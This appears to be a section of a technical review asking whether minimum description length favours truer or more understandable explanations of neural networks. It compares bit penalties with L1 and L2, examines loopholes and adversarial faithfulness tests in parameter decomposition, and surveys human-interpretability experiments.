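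*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* shows that description length under a universal code may depend very little on a network's connections. Its proof builds a transformer whose attention and neuron weights form an interpreter, which runs a program stored in the vectors of extra tokens placed before the input. The code for the weights gives each such network a description length equal to the length of its program, so two networks can have identical connections but very different description lengths. The paper regards this construction as a worst-case guarantee and recommends more flexible codes in practice, because emulating a step-by-step machine wastes a transformer's ability to compute in parallel.

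### Training on bits instead of weight sizes

Training methods rarely count connections directly. They usually penalise the sum of the absolute weights (L1), which favours zeros, or the sum of the squared weights (L2), which favours small weights. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) compared both with a penalty on the number of bits needed to describe the network.

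Their code covers the units, the connections and the weights, and writes every weight as a fraction. The weight 0.1 is 1/10, whose numerator and denominator have 5 binary digits in total. The weight 0.02234 is 1,117/50,000, which has 27. An L1 penalty is lower for 0.02234 because it is the smaller weight, even though it takes more bits to write.

They tested the penalties on six small artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets. For each language they started with a network that already predicted it perfectly. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read a string one symbol at a time. A genetic algorithm then randomly changed the units, connections and weights, and kept the networks with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. A good penalty should keep the perfect network or replace it with one that is at least as good. Each cell below gives the final network's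 size in bits, then the gap between its test error and the theoretical optimum.

| Language | Bits at the start | Bit penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some *a*'s, then as many *b*'s | 139 | 139 (0.1%) | 460 (0.2%) | 600 (11.4%) |
| The same, then as many *c*'s | 241 | 241 (0.0%) | 366 (0.1%) | 602 (3.2%) |
| One kind of bracket | 113 | 113 (0.1%) | 753 (7.5%) | 1,140 (10.7%) |
| Two kinds of bracket | 579 | 327 (2.0%) | 1,629 (16.1%) | 2,248 (21.3%) |
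| Nested sums | 967 | 431 (−0.4%) | 1,268 (1.0%) | 1,200 (1.4%) |
| A fragment of English | 870 | 414 (2.0%) | 1,215 (12.6%) | 1,330 (21.0%) |

The L1 networks took 1.5 to 6.7 times as many bits as those trained with the bit penalty, and none had a smaller test error relative to the optimum. Part of the increase in bits came from added units and connections. When Abudy and colleagues let only the weights and biases change, the differences shrank. On the first two languages, the networks trained with each of the three penalties stayed within 0.2% of the optimum. On the fragment of English, the network trained with the bit penalty ended 0.8% above the optimum, and the one trained with L1 ended 12.7% above it.

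They also trained networks on three of the languages by gradient descent, which can't use their bit penalty or L0. With L1, the weights of the network for one kind of bracket grew from 148 bits to 5,138, and with no penalty they grew to 4,876. These figures exaggerate the growth in useful information, because gradient descent leaves every weight with many digits and the code counts them all, needed or not. Hinton and van Camp's code, which gives each weight only the precision it needs, would give smaller totals. The gradient descent runs used only one penalty strength, and another might have done better.

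This is good evidence that the usual penalty for sparsity is a poor substitute for counting bits, at least in small networks that have to learn an exact rule. It is weaker evidence about sparsity itself, because Abudy and colleagues do not report how many weights were zero. They also give an argument that applies to any count of connections. A network could store an entire body of text in the digits of a single weight, so it would have one connection but an enormous description. Counting connections can therefore substitute for counting bits only if each weight has limited precision, as in all the 8-bit examples here.

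Finding the shortest network is harder than recognising it. The genetic algorithm started from a correct solution and ran on 252 processor cores for up to two days per experiment. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* used a mixture of bell curves, like the one in Hinton and van Camp, to construct a bit penalty that gradient descent can use. On an algorithmic task, this penalty favoured a hand-built network that was short and generalised well, but standard training from random weights never found such a network.

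The bit penalty also replaced two perfect networks with imperfect ones. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it replaced a correct network of 579 bits with a slightly wrong one of 327. The wrong network needed only 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so its total was 243 bits shorter. With many times more training strings, the correct network would have had the shorter total, because the wrong network's errors would have added more bits than its smaller size saved.

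### How many inputs the description covers

The number of inputs has the same effect on edges. In the two-layer example, the graph with 250,000 edges took 9.3 million bits and left 281 bits per token of the second layer unpredicted. A dense graph would have an edge for each of the 625 million pairs of latents. At 8 bits each it takes 5 billion bits, with no names needed. Suppose it predicts the second layer perfectly. The totals for both layers, in millions of bits and without the dictionaries, are then:

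| Tokens | No graph | Sparse graph | Dense graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 11 | 5,001 |
| 1 million | 2,810 | 1,695 | 6,405 |
| 100 million | 281,000 | 168,600 | 145,500 |

Each of the three has the shortest description at some dataset size. The sparse graph's is shortest between about 8,300 tokens and about 18 million, and the dense graph's is shortest above that. If the precision of the weights grew with the data, following the rule of ½ log₂ *n* bits per parameter, the dense graph's description would become the shortest at about 27 million tokens instead. If the dense graph predicted only 81% of the second layer's bits, against 80% for the sparse graph, its description would still become the shortest, but only after about 355 million tokens.

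Language models train on far more text than that. The small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* processed about 52 billion tokens in training. Over a dataset of that size, a 37-bit edge is worth including even if it saves only a billionth of a bit per token. Nearly any real influence between two latents, however weak, would save that much.

The dense graph, at 5 billion bits, isn't the shortest accurate description. Suppose the two sets of latents have only a layer of neurons like GPT-2's between them. That layer's 4.7 million weights take about 38 million bits, and the encoder that turns its output into latents takes another 154 million. If the layer and encoder give the same perfect predictions as the dense graph, their total description becomes shorter than the sparse graph's after about 650,000 tokens. For a large dataset, it is therefore hard to find a shorter description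 than one that uses the network's own dense weights.

The exception is a network that has few connections to begin with, such as the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. The sparse graph already includes every connection in these networks, so a denser graph can't shorten the description. When one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the sparse graph takes about 0.02 bits per possible connection, compared with 8 bits for a full table of weights.

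For a reader who wants to understand one input, writing down the weights of all 4,225 possible edges between the 65 active latents in each layer takes 33,800 bits. If only 10% of the weights are nonzero, a mask and the nonzero weights take about 5,360 bits. This reader gets a new list of edges for each input, so the saving of about 28,000 bits doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

But the reader must want the connections themselves. The second layer's latents take only 1,405 bits to send directly, so if the reader needed only their values, the message would be shorter without a graph. For a fair comparison, both graphs must also let the reader recompute the second layer's latents, or the network's output, to within the same tolerance. If errors counted only through the bits needed to correct them, the shortest message would again have no edges.

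The tolerance then determines how sparse the graph can be. A stricter tolerance requires keeping weaker connections, so a graph that keeps 10% of its edges at one tolerance may need half of them at another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* similarly proposes predicting how much accuracy a reader must want before each of its components is worth including. One decomposition would then give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and exact.

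Even for a reader of single inputs who wants to follow the computation, sparse edges between the given latents may not give the shortest description. If the 65 by 65 table has rank one, it takes 1,040 bits, about a fifth as many as the sparse version. With an extra node in the middle, it can be drawn with 130 edges, compared with about 420 for the sparse version. This reader therefore has good reason to prefer few edges at a fixed accuracy, provided the explanation may introduce new nodes.

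## Whether a shorter description is truer or easier to understand

The definition of description length does not guarantee that the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is closer to what the network really computes, or that it is easier to follow. Anyone who prefers the shorter one probably wants more than a description that uses fewer bits, and may be hoping for one of these properties.

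### A lookup table made of weights

The loophole that Braun and colleagues had to close is also a counterexample to the hope that a shorter description is truer. In the version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, someone invents a component for each training input that reproduces the network's output on that input by itself and counts as important only there. A remainder, which counts as unimportant on every input, makes the components add up to the network's real weights.

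Inventing a separate component for each of the 52 billion tokens that the network saw in training would give a short description of each input, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works. Naming one would take about 36 bits, compared with about 2,720 bits for the components that VPD uses at a typical position. However, someone could construct the invented components from the network's outputs alone, and they wouldn't help with a new input.

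Counting the dictionary's length would reveal the trick, as with any lookup table. But VPD's loss has no term for that length, and its frequency penalty even favours components that are rarely important. Counting the dictionary also would not reliably detect a milder version, which splits one real mechanism into a few dozen specialised ones, because over enough inputs the shorter descriptions could offset the length of the extra entries.

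VPD keeps the remedy of Braun and colleagues, which is that unimportant components must be removable in any combination. A made-up network with a single weight of 3 and 100 training inputs is enough to show why this works. The trick produces 100 components of 3 each and a remainder of −297. On the first input, the total weight depends on what stays in:

| Components kept | Total weight |
|---|---|
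| Only the first input's own | 3 |
| All 101 | 3 |
| The first input's and the second input's | 6 |
| All except the remainder | 300 |

A test that removed all the unimportant components at once would check only the first row, and the trick would pass. If the unimportant components can be removed in any combination, the total must stay near 3 in every row. A decomposition with one component of 3 and no remainder meets that requirement.

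The rule also counts both components as important when two components cancel each other, because removing either one alone changes the output, even though removing both does not.

Explanations of single inputs can then be combined. Suppose one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another. Any component only in the second set is unimportant on the first input, so adding it there should do no harm. The two sets together therefore explain both inputs. The lookup table is an exception, as its third row shows. The VPD team hopes to build up from single inputs to a narrow task, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole network by combining explanations like this.

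Removing things in every combination proves only as much as the choice of things allows. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, apply a similar requirement to the words of an input. They look for a graph that predicts the network's output whichever words they mask. Each node stands for a set of words that has an effect only when all of them are present, such as "take it easy". For two words A and B, the effect of the pair is

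v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither),

where *v* is the network's output with only those words visible. With a node for every possible set, the graph matches the output exactly, but that is true of any function at all. The informative result is that 10 to 100 sets are usually enough for a good approximation, although a sentence of 12 words has 4,096. Even so, two networks with the same outputs on all the masked sentences would get the same graph, however differently they worked inside. Testing a claim about mechanisms requires removing parts of the network.

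### How far the remedy works

VPD's decomposition of a language model only partly meets the requirement. In the test, an adversary adjusted the strengths of the unimportant components step by step to push the output as far as possible from the original, using the same strengths for a whole batch of text. The distance was the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

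| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8 nats (15.6 bits). The altered model still writes somewhat coherent text after 20 steps, but after 160 its predictions are much worse than uniform guessing. So the claim that the other components don't matter is roughly right for removals not chosen to do damage, but false if it covers every possible removal.

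A short description of a model's computation can differ considerably from what the model does. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a search for a small set of components that would still predict "her" with the rest removed, and six were enough. Four of them carry the information that the princess is female, and the other two indicate that a pronoun may follow "lost". Keeping only these six raises the probability of "her" to 0.895. They also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

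Most people would probably accept the six components as an explanation, even though the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005 when an adversary sets the strengths of all the other components. The six promote "her" without suppressing the computations that would predict other words. A search that had to withstand the adversary kept 150 components, and the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443. Naming 150 components takes about 1,990 bits, compared with 80 for the six. Even without an adversary, the short explanation looks suspect because it gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the model's own 0.586. Requiring the probability to stay close to the model's, instead of rewarding the correct word, might have ruled it out.

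The same thing happened when the team studied how the model closes an angle bracket. Removing the components that write the output of the second attention layer from the real model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model relies on them. In the explanation, where all the unimportant components are absent, removing these same components made no visible difference. Removing them lowered the probability, to 0.021, only when an adversary controlled the unimportant components. Someone who relied on the test without the adversary would have wrongly concluded that this layer was irrelevant.

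Even so, the team doesn't want complete robustness, because an unlimited adversary could exploit the noise from inactive circuits. If 1,000 such circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01 to the output, together they usually change it by about 0.3, but an adversary who removes the negative ones can raise it by about 5. A completely robust description would have to include all 1,000 circuits, although they matter only under a particular choice of removals. The team concedes that these circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so a description without them is only mostly faithful, but they think the shorter description is usually worth that loss.

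Their proposed standard is robustness to removals that someone might realistically perform. For example, an engineer might remove the components for biology and expect the model to behave as before on everything else. That removal is unlikely to line up with the noise on many unrelated inputs. The standard seems sensible, but it makes the required faithfulness of a description depend on what its reader plans to do, much as the number of bits does.

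The team tried one practical use. They changed the output direction of a single component that is active at the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small corrections to the same weight matrix. A correction trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more, and one trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. The team had picked an unusually easy case, so this shows only that some components are accurate enough to edit by hand.

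### Whether there is one right answer

If minimising description length reveals a network's real parts, different attempts should find the same ones. One way to check is to change the dictionary size. The reported rates of feature splitting are 57.0% for transcoder latents and 2.7% for VPD's components, but this is weak evidence because many components may have had no match.

The number of components in use is more convincing. With anywhere from half to four times its usual capacity, VPD always ended up with 6,500 to 7,000 components active at least once in a million tokens. Sparsity and accuracy also hardly changed. Transcoders used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested.

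The team also repeated the training with different random seeds and matched each unit to its nearest counterpart in another run. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two units point in the same direction.

| Units compared across seeds | Average similarity of the best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
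| VPD, directions that components read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that components write to | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD, whole components | 0.28 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |

VPD therefore seems to determine how many components a network has much more consistently than which ones. Transcoders score no better on similarity when they are also trained on the final output, so the low similarity isn't specific to splitting up weights. Training on the final output allows more solutions, because many different internal changes have the same effect on the predictions.

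Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct, though. The transcoders that agree best across runs are also the ones that split their latents as the dictionary grows. Singular value decomposition gives essentially the same answer every time, yet it can't find all five mechanisms in the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. Disagreement doesn't prove that a decomposition is wrong, either. The team suspects that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, all faithful. If so, choosing the description with the fewest bits would not identify a unique set of mechanisms, and an interpretation that depends on one component should be checked against other runs.

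### Evidence from raters

Much of the evidence that short explanations are easier to understand comes from work that assumes part of that conclusion. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by circuit size, so their comparison can't test whether people find small circuits easier to understand. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explicitly assumes, for its clustering method, that graphs with longer descriptions tend to be harder to understand.

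The team used a language model to judge VPD's components, with an odd-one-out test like Cao and colleagues'. When it ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD's components scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

Training transcoders on the final output lets them predict it better with the same number of active latents, so their descriptions are shorter for a given accuracy. But their latents were harder for the judge to interpret, which is a small piece of evidence against a simple link between brevity and understanding. The test rates one unit at a time, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow an explanation that uses 205 units.

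The evidence for sparse connections is more favourable, since far more of the nonzero weights are interpretable in weight-sparse models than in ordinary ones. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* also counts every zero weight as trivially interpretable. That is fair for a single weight, but it makes the overall share of interpretable weights high almost by definition, because most weights in a weight-sparse model are zero.

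### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested people on simpler models than these, varying the number of lines, operations or inputs instead of bits. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports six experiments with 367 participants who had passed practice questions. Participants used lists of rules to work out which foods or medicines would suit aliens. The aliens were imaginary so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The lists varied in length and in how many new concepts they introduced.

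Each extra line added about one second to the time people took, and each extra concept added about six. Neither had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions told people to put accuracy before speed. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they defined it once and then used its name.

A code that replaces repeated patterns with names seems to make things worse for the reader here, but each named concept appeared only twice, so naming it saved little or no text. Under MDL, two uses would not necessarily justify a new dictionary entry. Someone who met the same concept hundreds of times might benefit from a name, but the participants were like a receiver who gets one explanation and has to learn the dictionary first.

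Familiarity with the concept also matters. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper in the same line of experiments, cites a finding by Schmid and colleagues that intermediate concepts people recognise sometimes help them predict a program's output faster. It also cites work in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret than smaller ones.

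Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured something closer to the description length of each input. They asked 1,000 people to work through decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand, and then predict the output for a slightly changed input. For each input they counted the operations the model performs. The same decision tree might need 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. People took longer and made more mistakes as the count rose. This supports keeping the description of each input short, though the three kinds of model also require different sorts of operation.

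Being able to predict a model doesn't necessarily help people use it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) found, in experiments with 3,800 participants, that people could best predict a model's output when the model had few inputs and they could see how it worked. But they were no better at following its good advice. Seeing how the model worked also made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

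The best kind of explanation also depends on the task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared sparse, faithful and robust explanations. Sparse explanations were best for predicting a model's output under time pressure, but faithful ones were just as good without time pressure. Faithful explanations were best for checking whether a model used forbidden features, and robust ones were best for predicting how its output would change with the input. A safety audit is more like checking for forbidden features than making quick predictions, so these results give only limited support for sparsity in audits.

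People's preferences are a separate matter. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable agency* that psychologists have found that whether people prefer simple explanations to complex ones depends on the context.

### Familiar concepts and minimal codes

The general objection is that people need familiar concepts to understand a description, and a minimal code may not use them. A well-compressed file must look like random bits, because any remaining pattern could be used to shorten it further. Ordinary language has many such patterns, which help readers guess what comes next and notice mistakes.

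Even a circuit with a short description has to be translated into familiar terms. *ADAG* (2026) points out that researchers who have found and verified a circuit still have to work out what each node does and whether the steps form a recognisable algorithm. It groups nodes with similar patterns of influence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) addresses the related problem that most attribution graphs have too many nodes to interpret by hand, and groups nodes by how they respond to a set of test prompts. Grouping makes a graph shorter, but it helps only if the reader can understand each group's label.

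Ayonrinde and colleagues would reply that independent additivity rules out such codes. Among the remaining codes, a shorter description means fewer separate things to understand. But additivity alone doesn't make an explanation true. The lookup table satisfies it trivially, since each input uses only one component.

Another reply is to include the reader's knowledge in the code, as Gauderis and colleagues do with their term for interpretation. Suppose a reader already has 10,000 concepts. Naming one takes about 13 bits, while specifying an unfamiliar direction in GPT-2's activations takes 6,144 bits at 8 bits per number. Familiar concepts would then have the shorter description whenever they fit equally well. But this code would also favour a familiar explanation over the network's real computation, unless the tolerance for error was strict enough to exclude that explanation.

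Additivity also does not guarantee that a reader can interpret each part. One of the six components in the explanation of "her" is active on female names and text about women, but also in other contexts, many of them apparently scientific. A component in the explanation of the angle bracket seems to be active between some pair of opening and closing symbols, but the team could not work out which ones.
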